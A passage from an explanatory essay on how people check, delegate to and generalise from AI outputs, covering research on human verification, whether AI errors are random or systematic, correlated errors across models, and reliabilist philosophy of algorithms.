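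The experiment supports the prediction that too much trust makes work faster but worse, though it tested no people, only one AI model that was told its costs explicitly. It couldn't test whether the rate of undetected errors stays constant, because nine lookups caught every planted error. The smaller model also made no errors of its own in 140 drafts. Under Lijo's formulas, it is better to trust a drafter that accurate, and checking every line would mostly waste time.

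### When someone else pays for the error

Lijo's worker counts the later harm from an error as her own, but it often falls on her employer or a customer. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses whether to give a task to an AI and how carefully to check the result. If she finds an error, she redoes the task. Depending on her abilities, her best choice is to do the task by hand, delegate it without checking, or delegate it and check. A small difference in how well she detects errors can abruptly change which of these is best.

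In their main example, the worker succeeds at 75% of tasks and the AI at 65%. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while her institution gains 14 and loses 12. Her effort also reduces the institution's payoff, by 30% as much as it reduces her own. Suppose she can't detect the AI's errors at all, and doing the task by hand takes effort that reduces her payoff by 2. Working by hand gives her 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 2 = 2.5, and delegating gives her 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1. She delegates, and the institution's payoff falls from 6.9 to 4.9. She knows exactly how accurate the AI is and has chosen rationally, but she delegates too much from the institution's point of view.

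Mistaken distrust of the AI would have prevented this. If she believed it succeeded at only 60% of tasks, delegating would seem worth 2.4, so she would work by hand and the institution would keep its 6.9. Huang and colleagues find that underestimating an AI generally reduces this kind of harm, but also stops workers who are good at checking from achieving gains. A more accurate AI can also lower the institution's payoff. A worker whose effort costs 1 does the task by hand when the AI succeeds 65% of the time but delegates when it succeeds 70% of the time, and the payoff falls from 7.2 to 6.2.

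In the model, employers can encourage checking by paying for it directly, if they can observe it. Time pressure can discourage it, because a worker without enough time to do the task or check the AI's output properly may delegate the task and accept the output unchecked. So if the patient's clinic tells her that a doctor reviews every AI recommendation, she should ask how long the doctor has for each one.

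The model covers one worker and one task, and leaves out how people's skills improve or fade as they use AI. To show how real data could fit into it, Huang and colleagues used one clinician's readings of 38 sets of chest X-rays. The clinician agreed fully with the experts on 17 sets when working alone and on 15 with the AI's help, and took about a third less time with the AI. The AI alone agreed with the experts on 14. One would expect this pattern from a worker who delegates too much, but the difference is only two cases.

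### How well people check

Some people decide whether to check an output by how it looks. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed Americans in May 2025. Three quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they did so at least sometimes, and 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues point out that judging by appearance fails when errors are hard to spot. Other people decide by the stakes. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% of people said high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check.

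Whether people check an AI's output may depend more on habit than on the output itself. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six questions and a chatbot that answered half of them wrongly. Participants could search the web with one click. Some checked every answer and others checked none, and their existing attitudes to chatbots mattered more than the answers did. People may need help deciding which outputs to check. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants checked wrong answers more than right ones only when the interface showed certain signs of the AI's uncertainty. With one such sign, they reported searching the internet for 51% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones.

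People who do check may still miss the error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers used an AI agent to write short pieces of code. Some of the code had a defect that the automatic tests didn't catch, and the programmers knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 of these defects (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the extra time must have gone into repairs.

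A visible failure made the programmers more careful, but perhaps not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small. The programmers also caught more defects in the second half of the study, after seeing how their earlier code had done, so feedback or practice may help.

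A low error rate can make checking harder. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) cites a long line of research in which people watching for a signal miss it more often as it becomes rarer and the watch gets longer. In Lijo's model, this would raise k. If k rose from 5 minutes to 20 because the worker's attention had drifted, checking would be worthwhile only at error rates above 3.4%. A worker whose AI errs in 2% of drafts should then either find a better way of checking or not check.

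### Teachers and the AI's grades

People may also leave an error in place even when the right answer is in front of them. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers, each marked correct or incorrect, and a grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair grade was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. The rest saw only one correct answer, so the fair grade was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the grade came from a colleague or from an AI, and asked what grade the work deserved.

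A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points away from the fair grade. When the grade was too harsh, teachers' final grades were on average 1.38 points from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had given the original and 1.58 points if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased this distance by 0.30 points, which gives their headline figure of 22%. The unadjusted difference is 0.20 points, or about 14%. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference.

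The label matters less here than how poorly the teachers corrected grades from either source. Even when the harsh grade came from a colleague, the teachers' own grades were on average nearly half as far from the fair grade as the harsh grade was. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers deferred to the harsh AI because its strictness made it seem competent. But the teachers rated the grader's ability only after choosing their own grade, and on average rated the AI below a colleague.

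The teachers weren't enthusiastic about AI grading either. Their willingness to let AI grade averaged −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5. Evidently, people can view a system unfavourably and still not correct its mistakes. The study covers only one grade per teacher, in a survey that didn't affect any real student, and teachers might take more care with their own classes. They would also have to work out which answers were correct, which the survey did for them.

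### When human review works

Review works better when the reviewer already knows the facts. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, reports that human editing reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an AI draft that recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed the false details from their notes, and the one who didn't was the least experienced.

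Omissions are harder to catch, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. The heart patient's pharmacist might spot a wrong dose at once but not realise that the AI had overlooked the patient's old ulcer. The patient can make the check much more useful by telling the pharmacist about the ulcer.

If the pharmacist caught only 39% of wrong recommendations, as the programmers did with hidden defects, phoning would be her best option only until the AI's error rate reached about 7%, compared with 19% before. Above that, she should reject the recommendation. Poor checking therefore strengthens the case for rejecting the output of an AI that errs often and for accepting the output of one that rarely errs.

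*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that showing radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen for themselves. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI alone than to a radiologist with the AI's help.

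### Outputs that nobody can check in time

High stakes are a much stronger reason to refuse an AI output when nobody can check it. A passenger in a driverless car, for example, can't check each turn before the car makes it, so the choice is again between relying and refusing. If nobody could check the 90-minute brief, using the AI would be worthwhile only if the expected loss from errors, 600q minutes, was less than the 84 minutes it saved, so q would have to be below 14%. If an error lost 6,000 minutes instead of 600, the limit would be 1.4%. For a worker who can check, the same tenfold increase adds only about 12 minutes to the total time she can expect to spend or lose by using the AI, because she checks for longer and catches more errors.

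Testing the system beforehand can partly make up for this. The passenger can look at the car's crash record, and a company can let an AI answer ten customers and read the replies before it answers ten thousand. Checking afterwards is too late for the first decision but can inform the next one, if people notice what went wrong. Digital Health Insights describes experiments by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues, in which an AI wrongly classified patients by how sensitive they were to a treatment. In one experiment the treatment did nothing, and patients healed equally often with and without it. The doctors taking part still didn't notice the AI's mistake from the results, and did no better than people without medical training. To learn from outcomes, a clinic should compare patients who followed the AI's advice with similar patients who didn't, because some patients would have recovered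 anyway.

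## The belief that AI errs at random

A worker who checks an AI's drafts can save a lot of time if she knows which drafts are likely to be wrong. Many people doubt that anyone can know this, because they think AI makes mistakes at random. A *random error* is one with no pattern that a user can predict, while a *systematic error* recurs under the same conditions because it has a stable cause. Someone who calls AI errors random could mean any of four things:

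- They come at unpredictable times.
- They are unrelated to the topic or difficulty of the task.
- They are as likely to be severe as minor.
- They do not repeat when someone runs the same task again.

An error can be random in one of these senses and systematic in another. Suppose a medical AI overlooks old stomach ulcers whenever it recommends a blood thinner. The error repeats whenever anyone runs the same records through the system. But a clinic that hasn't noticed the cause will think the errors come at random times, because nobody knows when the next patient with an ulcer will arrive.

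### What each claim would mean for a user

If AI errors come at unpredictable times, users can't avoid them by choosing when to use the AI. A patient who worries about a tired surgeon can ask for a morning operation, but she can't take a similar precaution with a chatbot. However, errors that are spread evenly over time make a record of checked outputs more useful, because the outputs someone checked in March are representative of those in April.

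If errors are unrelated to topic and difficulty, people have to check every kind of output equally. In Lijo's model of a worker who checks financial drafts, an error rate of 2% makes it worthwhile to spend 4.3 minutes on each draft, after which about 0.85% of drafts still contain an error. If all the errors instead fall in the fifth of the drafts that concern foreign companies, the error rate there is 10%. A worker who knows this can spend 12.3 minutes on each of those drafts and no time on the others. She then averages 2.5 minutes per draft, and only 0.17% of all drafts still contain an error, even though the AI is no more accurate.

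If severe errors are as common as minor ones, a low error rate is less reassuring. People might then reasonably avoid using AI for any task where the worst possible error would be unbearable. A clinic could let it choose acne creams but not blood thinners, even if it were equally accurate with both.

If an AI's errors don't repeat, asking again is an easy way to reduce them. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of answering a yes-or-no question wrongly, independently each time it is asked. Someone who asks three times and takes the majority answer will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. If the AI instead repeats its wrong answers, she will still be wrong 10% of the time, and will probably feel surer of a wrong answer after seeing it three times.

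### Beliefs about severe errors

Escoe, Vanbergen and Irmak (2022), in *To Err is (Not) Human*, proposed that consumers expect AI to make fewer errors than people but to be more likely to make a severe one. They think people learn from using computers that a wildly wrong response is as likely as a slightly wrong one. They published the work as a two-page conference summary, and no full article seems to have followed.

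In their first two studies, participants saw a graph with two lines, each showing how often a surgeon made errors of different severity. The steeper line showed more errors overall, most of them minor. The flatter line showed fewer errors, with major ones about as common as minor ones. Participants said which line better represented a robot surgeon and which a human one. Another group did the same for a driverless car and a human driver. Most people matched the flatter line to the AI, both for surgeons (χ² = 9.33, p = .002) and for drivers (χ² = 8.00, p = .005). The summary gives no percentages, but if each study had 100 participants, the majorities would be about 65% and 64%.

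The two lines differed in both the number of errors and their severity, so someone who believed that robots make fewer mistakes, but had no view about how severe those mistakes are, would also have chosen the flatter line.

The other studies tested whether the belief affects people's choices. Participants who imagined receiving an expensive parcel were more averse to delivery by AI than those who imagined receiving a cheap one (5.35 against 4.65, t = 2.01, p = .047). This result fits the theory, but any belief that AI is worse at delivering parcels would also explain it, since worse service matters more when the parcel is valuable.

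In the medical study, participants imagined going to an emergency room with stomach pain and a fever. Some needed an X-ray, where only minor errors were possible. Others needed surgery to remove the appendix, where errors could be minor, moderate or severe. The type of error changed how people responded to AI (F(1, 296) = 36.5, p < .001). They preferred a human for the surgery (p < .001) but had no preference between a human and AI for the X-ray (p = .406). However, patients already expect a machine to take an X-ray, and they may want a human surgeon for reasons unrelated to the severity of errors.

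The last study was about riding a tram with a human or an AI operator. Escoe and colleagues used age as a rough measure of risk aversion, because younger people tend to underestimate the risk of serious consequences when driving. When the description mentioned severe errors, age made no difference to how people responded to the AI operator. When it mentioned only minor errors, older people were less willing to ride with the AI and younger people more willing (p < .001 for this pattern, and p = .013 for the difference between the two conditions). Escoe and colleagues infer that older people imagined severe errors even when the description didn't mention them. Older people might instead be less comfortable with driverless trams. But then age should have mattered in both conditions, unless the mention of severe errors put nearly everyone off.

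The studies make it plausible that many people associate AI with rare but terrible mistakes. They don't show that people think severe and minor errors are equally likely. To test that, researchers would need to ask participants what share of an AI's errors they expect to be severe.

### Expectations about difficulty

People expect AI errors to follow some pattern, similar to that of human errors. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, took 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test and measured the difficulty of each by the share of people who got it wrong. They rewarded participants for correctly predicting whether ChatGPT, or a randomly chosen person, would get a question right. Participants expected both to do worse on questions that are harder for people, but as difficulty rose, their expectations fell only about half as steeply for ChatGPT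 as for a person. If they learned that ChatGPT had failed a different question, they became more pessimistic when that question was easy for people than when it was hard.

These expectations were wrong for GPT-3.5, the version of ChatGPT in the study. It answered 82% of the questions correctly, compared with 67% for people, but it was no more likely to fail a question that people found hard than one they found easy.

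In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux had participants choose 60 times between a human and an AI, learning each time whether their choice had succeeded, and then commit to one or the other for ten easy questions and for ten hard ones. People were right on 78% of the easy questions and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI was right on 66% of both. The best plan was to use people for the easy questions and the AI for the hard ones, which gets an average of 14.4 out of 20 right, compared with 13.2 for using the AI throughout. When the AI had a name and a human-like manner, 34% of participants used it throughout. When the AI appeared as a neutral black box, 15% did, apparently because they were more willing to believe that it could be better than people at hard questions and worse at easy ones.

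The effect may not hold for every task. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), 577 people could use an AI to generate diagrams. They used it less when it made more errors, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones.

A person can consistently expect AI to fail at hard tasks and expect its errors to be as likely severe as minor. Someone might think that a robot surgeon fails mostly at difficult operations, and that its failures are as likely to be fatal as trivial. But the reasons behind the two beliefs are in some tension. If people have learned that computers are as likely to make wild mistakes as slight ones, a wild mistake should not lower their opinion of an AI more than a slight one does.

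Dreyfuss and Raux found that it does. They showed parents real conversations in which Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice, had misunderstood a question. To illustrate the difference between a reasonable and an unreasonable misunderstanding, they imagine a parent who asks which car seat to buy. One useless answer explains where in the car to install the seat, and another recommends baby food. In the experiment, other parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless. Yet participants' expectations of the chatbot fell 80% more after unreasonable answers, and 39% of them then chose a link to it over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw reasonable mistakes. (A strange answer isn't necessarily a harmful one, so this doesn't directly contradict Escoe and colleagues.)

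### Generalising from one failure to others

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) found in *Algorithmic Transference*, across 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants, that people generalise more from AI failures than from human ones. They would not do this if they thought that AI errors had no pattern at all, because they would then learn nothing about one system from a mistake by another.

In one study, participants read a news story about an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose home care was mistakenly cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the mistake, and half that a person had. They then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to miscalculate. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. In another study, people who worked or had trained in technology showed a similar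 gap, 5.30 against 4.78, and a test of knowledge about algorithms did not predict who generalised more.

Longoni and colleagues attribute the gap to a belief that algorithms are all much alike. When they told participants that the states' algorithms had little in common because different contractors had trained them, the rating for the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a person. The gap also disappeared when a person would make the final decision with the second algorithm's help. A general dislike of algorithms would not have gone away so easily. Participants' responses were reasonable, because someone who believes that two systems are alike should generalise from one to the other, and should do so less after learning that they differ.

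The inference can harm people if it is wrong. In three further studies, participants who read about an algorithm's failure were less willing than those who read about a human failure to apply for benefits or consumer protection from a different agency that used an algorithm.

Across four experiments, *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found that people generalise AI errors more widely than human ones. The researchers attribute this to a perception that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports that people also generalise between tasks. Users form an overall expectation of a system that does many things, so their experience of it on one task affects whether they use it for another.

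Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, compared AI with something that really is random. Their 900 participants looked at 24 sequences of eight successes and failures, and decided each time whether to count on the next outcome being a success. Some believed that the sequences were an AI's predictions of share prices, some that they were a human's, and some that they were dice rolls, but all of them saw the same sequences. When a sequence contained mostly successes instead of mostly failures, the share who counted on another success was 56 percentage points higher for the AI, 61 points higher for the human and 30 points higher for the dice. (Some increase made sense even for the dice, because the number needed for a success varied between sequences and participants didn't know it.)

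When the successes came late in a sequence instead of early, participants were about 14 points less likely to expect another success from the dice, as if a failure were due. The difference was close to zero for the AI and the human. So although people call AI errors random, they don't seem to expect an AI's record to behave like a series of dice rolls.

### The case that AI errors lack human patterns

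In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue that people can often guess where others will go wrong. People make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge, and they make more when tired. Their mistakes also cluster, so a person who makes one calculus mistake will probably make others. People who are bad at calculus also tend to admit it. Society has built its safeguards around these patterns. For example, casinos rotate their dealers, and hospitals mark the limb a surgeon will operate on.

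Schneier and Sanders think that large language models (the systems behind chatbots) lack these patterns. Their errors seem to occur at random times and evenly across topics. A model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats. The models also sound just as confident when they are wrong. So a business that sees a model discuss profits sensibly can't be sure that the model won't "forget what money is".

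This supports the claims about timing and topic but not the one about severity, because Schneier and Sanders deny that AI mistakes differ from human ones in frequency or severity. They also suggest asking a model the same question several times in different words and combining the answers, which helps only if its errors vary. They argue from examples of early 2025 models, and researchers have since measured most of what they describe.

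### Whether errors come without warning

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks. One, GAIA, requires web browsing and multi-step reasoning. The other, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service. After each task, the researchers asked the model how confident it was that it had succeeded.

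These ratings match actual success rates much better in recent models than in older ones, so recent models succeed on about 80% of the tasks they rate at 80%. But a model that succeeds on 80% of all tasks could achieve this by rating every task at 80%, which would not help anyone find the failures. *Discrimination*, the ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones case by case, generally improved on the customer service tasks. On GAIA it did not improve noticeably, and it got worse in some of the newest models.

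The claim about timing is therefore partly true. AI systems don't get tired, so the time of day doesn't help predict when they will fail. A low confidence rating is a useful warning on some tasks, though a high one doesn't always mean an error is unlikely. Errors can also cluster after an update, as may have happened with Waymo's cars around school buses.

### Whether topic and difficulty matter

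The best evidence that errors depend on the task comes from Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which *Nature* published in 2026. They rate each task on 18 scales by how much it requires of things like logical reasoning or knowledge of a particular field. They also test a model on thousands of rated tasks to find the highest level it can handle on each scale. If a task needs level 4 on a scale where the model reaches only level 2, they predict that the model will fail.

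Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that the method, which Microsoft helped develop, predicts with about 88% accuracy whether models such as GPT-4o will succeed on unfamiliar tasks. That figure is hard to judge alone, because if a model succeeds on 80% of tasks, always predicting success would be right 80% of the time. More strikingly, the same model can score above 90% on less demanding reasoning tests and below 15% on more demanding ones, which could not happen if errors were unrelated to difficulty.

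Dreyfuss and Raux found that GPT-3.5's errors had nothing to do with how hard the questions were for people. But their questions all came from school mathematics, where a question may be hard for pupils because of a trap that doesn't affect a language model. Over a much wider range of tasks, from simple sums to advanced proofs, the demands on people and models overlap more. Zhou and colleagues also show that a task can be difficult for a reason unrelated to the ability it is meant to test. For example, ten easy additions need no more mathematical ability than one, but a model that gets each right 98% of the time will get all ten right only 82% of the time.

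So errors are related to topic and difficulty, and the second claim is false. An ordinary user may still be unable to predict them, because few people have an ability profile of the system they are using or can rate a question on 18 scales. The heart patient can't tell from the wording of her question whether the system handles that kind of question well. Her clinic could find out by testing the system on different kinds of patients, and then tell her.

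### Whether severe errors are as common as minor ones

Rabanser and colleagues also found that most of the models' rule violations in the customer service tasks were of low or moderate severity. The most common kind was a wrong charge or refund, and the most capable models broke the rules least often. An AI model judged the severity, and no human agents did the same tasks for comparison. The result counts against the idea that severe errors are generally as common as minor ones, but errors in tasks such as airline refunds are a poor guide to errors in surgery.

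For driverless cars, one of Escoe and colleagues' examples, the evidence points the opposite way from the popular belief. Waymo's reported reductions of 82% in injury crashes and 95% in crashes with serious injuries or deaths imply that an injury crash involving one of its cars was less than a third as likely to be serious as one involving a human driver. Where and how fast the cars drive may partly explain the difference, but the pattern is not one of rare and unusually terrible errors.

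The claim that AI errors are as likely to be severe as minor is therefore false in both settings. It could be true elsewhere, because severity depends on what people do with an output as well as on the system. If a chatbot mistakes one drug for another, the same error is likely to do more harm when a nurse is filling a syringe than when a student is revising for an exam.

### Whether errors repeat

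Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times to find out whether failures repeat. Where they could, they chose settings meant to remove deliberate randomness from the models' answers. If a model succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency score for that task is (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A model that succeeds on four attempts out of five scores 0.36.

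Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem, so their attempts vary more. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning also made some models fail. On long tasks like these, a second attempt may well succeed where the first failed, and one success is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

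Errors on factual questions seem to be more stable, because even different models make the same ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% one would expect if they chose among the wrong answers at random. With 349 models and questions that mostly had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. The more accurate two models were, the more they tended to agree in their errors, even if they came from different companies. (Students also fall for the same tempting wrong options, so chance is a rather low standard of comparison.)

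*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

AI models also tend to make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about the future, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The true difference is probably smaller, because the human range comes from an earlier study, and an unexpected event makes all good forecasters wrong in the same direction.

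AI errors often don't repeat on long tasks with many steps, but they often do on questions of fact or law. A user who gets the same answer five times can rule out a random slip, but the model may have made the same mistake each time.

### Asking a second model

A user who can't rely on asking again might ask a different model. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how much this helps when two models judge whether claims are true. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

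p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, and their errors are independent, both will accept only 0.5%. With a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues found between models' answers, both will accept 2.1%. A second opinion still removes more than half the errors that the better model would let through, but about four times as many remain as a user would expect if she assumed the errors were independent.

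Choosing models from different developers helps only a little. In tests on 15 openly available models, pairs from different families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36 by one method of reading the models' internal states). But both models in a different-family pair accepted false claims almost as often as both models in a same-family pair, 8.9% against 9.8%, and by another method slightly more often. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as its developer.

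A user can also catch some errors by asking a question in reverse. If a model accepts both "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two", she can tell that one answer is wrong without knowing any arithmetic. But if it accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, its answers are consistent and she won't notice the error. Gorbett and colleagues also tried to detect shared errors from the models' internal states. They tested detectors on pairs of claims that two models had both accepted, one false and one true. The better detectors picked out the false claim 77% to 82% of the time on familiar kinds of claims, but only about 65% of the time on unfamiliar ones. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time. Even shared errors therefore leave some trace, but using it requires access to the models' internal states.

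### When generalising is warranted

One failure is evidence of others when they are likely to share a cause. This is clearest with copies of one system. If a clerk in Arkansas miscalculates one woman's care because he misread a form, the clerk at the next desk probably won't make the same mistake. But a faulty rule in an algorithm will cause the same mistake for everyone whose case falls under that rule, in every office that uses the algorithm. People are therefore right to generalise more widely from the algorithm's mistake than from the clerk's, as long as they stay within one system and one kind of case.

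Generalising from one system to another requires a reason to think that they share the fault. Longoni and colleagues doubt that government algorithms are much alike, since agencies build their own or hire different contractors. A failure in Michigan's system is therefore weak evidence about Arkansas's. For chatbots, the public's belief that they are all alike is closer to the truth. If two models each err on 10% of questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.25, learning that one is wrong about a question raises the chance that the other is wrong about it from 10% to about 33%. A patient who discovers that one chatbot has given her bad advice about grapefruit should be wary of the next one's advice on it, but she has learned much less about whether either can read a blood test.

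Human experience misleads people most when they generalise from easy tasks to hard ones. A doctor who couldn't spell "stomach" would worry patients, because people who fail at easy things usually fail at harder ones too. But GPT-3.5's mistakes on easy mathematics questions did not mean that it was bad at hard ones. Likewise, a model that solves a difficult problem may still fail a simple one.

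## Whether one grotesque error should end reliance

A system that is nearly always right can occasionally make an error that no competent person would make. Some people would stop relying on it at once. The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave them a reason to do so when he argued that one such error can destroy a system's claim to be a source of knowledge, even if its error rate barely changes. He was criticizing reliabilism, a theory about what makes beliefs justified.

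### Reliabilism about people and algorithms

According to *reliabilism*, a belief is justified if the process that produced it mostly produces true beliefs. Alvin Goldman, who gave the theory its best-known form in 1979, contrasted perception, memory and good reasoning with wishful thinking and guesswork. Beddor explains in *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (2026) that most reliabilists allow justified beliefs to be false, because a reliable process doesn't have to be perfect. Goldman set no exact success rate, since he thought the ordinary idea of justification was vague. The believer doesn't need to show that the process is reliable. Someone with good eyesight who sees a tree can justifiably believe it is there without knowing how eyes work.

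Schmidt and Blatt start from *computational reliabilism*, which applies this idea to algorithms. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán defends a version in which a person is justified in believing an output if a reliable algorithm produced it. Vallor and Wu (2020) argue in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* that people implicitly adopt reliabilism about machine learning.

Durán argues that an algorithm needs more than a good record to be reliable. People should also look for other *reliability indicators*, such as technical performance, the scientific knowledge built into the algorithm, and scrutiny by scientists and the public. In 2016, two computer scientists presented a program that classified people in identity photographs as criminals or non-criminals and scored about 95% on a standard measure of accuracy. Durán denies that this score justified believing that a particular person was a criminal,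 because the program used facial measurements and no theory of crime.

### Roger and the hippopotamus

In a 2020 talk, Humphreys imagined a man called Roger who labels pictures. Roger is almost always right about which ones show cubes, so people conclude that he can recognize cubes. Then he labels a picture of a cube as a hippopotamus. Humphreys thought this should undermine people's confidence in all of Roger's beliefs about cubes, including the correct ones.

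Suppose Roger has labelled 10,000 pictures and made ten mistakes. His error rate is 0.1% whether he mistook ten cubes for slightly squashed boxes or mistook nine for boxes and one for a hippopotamus. A reliabilist who looks only at the error rate must treat both records alike. Humphreys called mistakes like the hippopotamus "statistically insignificant but serious errors", and held that they can undermine a claim to reliability however rare they are.

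*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) illustrates the challenge with a face recognition program that helps police identify suspects. The program has an excellent record, but one day it identifies the wrong person. A reliabilist expert witness could still call it reliable. That may be tolerable if the court also has DNA evidence, but it is more worrying if the program's match is the main evidence.

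The program's error is terrible, but it isn't strange, because human witnesses also mistake one face for another. Roger's error harms nobody, but it is serious because it is so strange.

### Strange errors and the oncologist

Philosophers who have developed Humphreys's argument call an error *strange* if it results from a feature of the input that people wouldn't notice or would think irrelevant, and if it would strike them as wildly wrong if they knew the right answer. In a famous case, researchers made tiny changes to a photograph of a panda, and an image classifier then labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. Strange errors can also happen without tampering. A system that chooses among hundreds of neurological diagnoses might mistake a brain tumour for meningitis because of a pattern in the scan that no doctor would notice.

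People who judge a human expert by an error rate have a rough idea of what the errors will be like, because they make similar ones. Someone who misidentifies a hippopotamus in a blurred photograph will probably call it an elephant or a rhinoceros. A classifier may group things quite differently, so its error rate gives people less information than the same rate would for a human.

Suppose an oncologist considers a patient eligible for chemotherapy and an AI system classifies her as ineligible. The oncologist has been right 950 times in 1,000, and the AI 990 times. If only error rates matter, the AI's answer is better justified. Those who stress strange errors don't accept that conclusion, because the AI's ten mistakes might be much stranger than the oncologist's fifty. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) notes that computational reliabilism favours deferring to whichever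 of the two is more reliable, but concludes that the theory can't yet resolve conflicts of this kind.

The example only weakly supports the argument, because eligibility is a yes-or-no question and neither answer can be a grotesque error like the hippopotamus. A wrong "no" is the same error whatever led to it. If the two make their mistakes independently, they will disagree about 59 patients in 1,000, and the AI will be right about 50 of them. An oncologist who knows only the two records should therefore expect the AI to be right in those cases.

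Strangeness could help the oncologist decide when to overrule the AI, if it were visible. Suppose the AI also gives reasons, and in eight of the 1,000 cases any oncologist would find them absurd, such as ruling out chemotherapy because of the patient's postcode. If six of those eight recommendations are wrong, the oncologist should overrule the AI when its reasons look absurd and follow it otherwise, because it errs in only four of the other 992 cases. A reliabilist can accept this by treating "believing the AI when its reasons look absurd" as a separate, unreliable process. Reliabilism has a well-known difficulty in settling how narrowly to describe a process, much like the difficulty of choosing a reference class for an error rate.

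### Durán's reply

Durán takes Humphreys's challenge seriously but worries that abandoning an algorithm after a single grotesque error may do more harm than good. He thinks people should first find out whether the error was random or systematic.

A random error might happen because two parts of a program finished in an unusual order, and nobody may be able to reproduce it. Durán calls this "epistemic bad luck" and compares it to a student who understands the mathematics but guesses one exam answer wrongly. Such an error is no reason to stop considering the algorithm reliable.

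Durán proposes detecting systematic errors by running the algorithm at least twice under similar conditions. If independent runs produce the same grotesque error, bad luck is a very unlikely explanation. Suppose a random glitch and a systematic fault initially seem equally likely. If a glitch would produce the error once in 10,000 runs, and a systematic fault would produce it every time, a single repetition makes the fault 10,000 times as likely as the glitch.

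Durán traces systematic errors to reliability indicators that were inadequate, incorrect or missing, and gives a different condition for each:

- **Inadequate indicators** work only in some circumstances. A face recognition program tested on uncovered faces may fail when people wear masks. Users should suspend their judgment that it is reliable until the masks come off or its developers adapt it to them. In the same way, someone's eyesight may be reliable for spotting a barn on a clear day but not in fog.
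- **Incorrect indicators** were never good grounds for belief, like the accuracy score of the program that classified criminals. People may keep using an indicator until a better one becomes available that would undermine their belief, and must then switch to it. Once they have access to social and psychological theories of crime, they can no longer defend the program by its accuracy with facial measurements.
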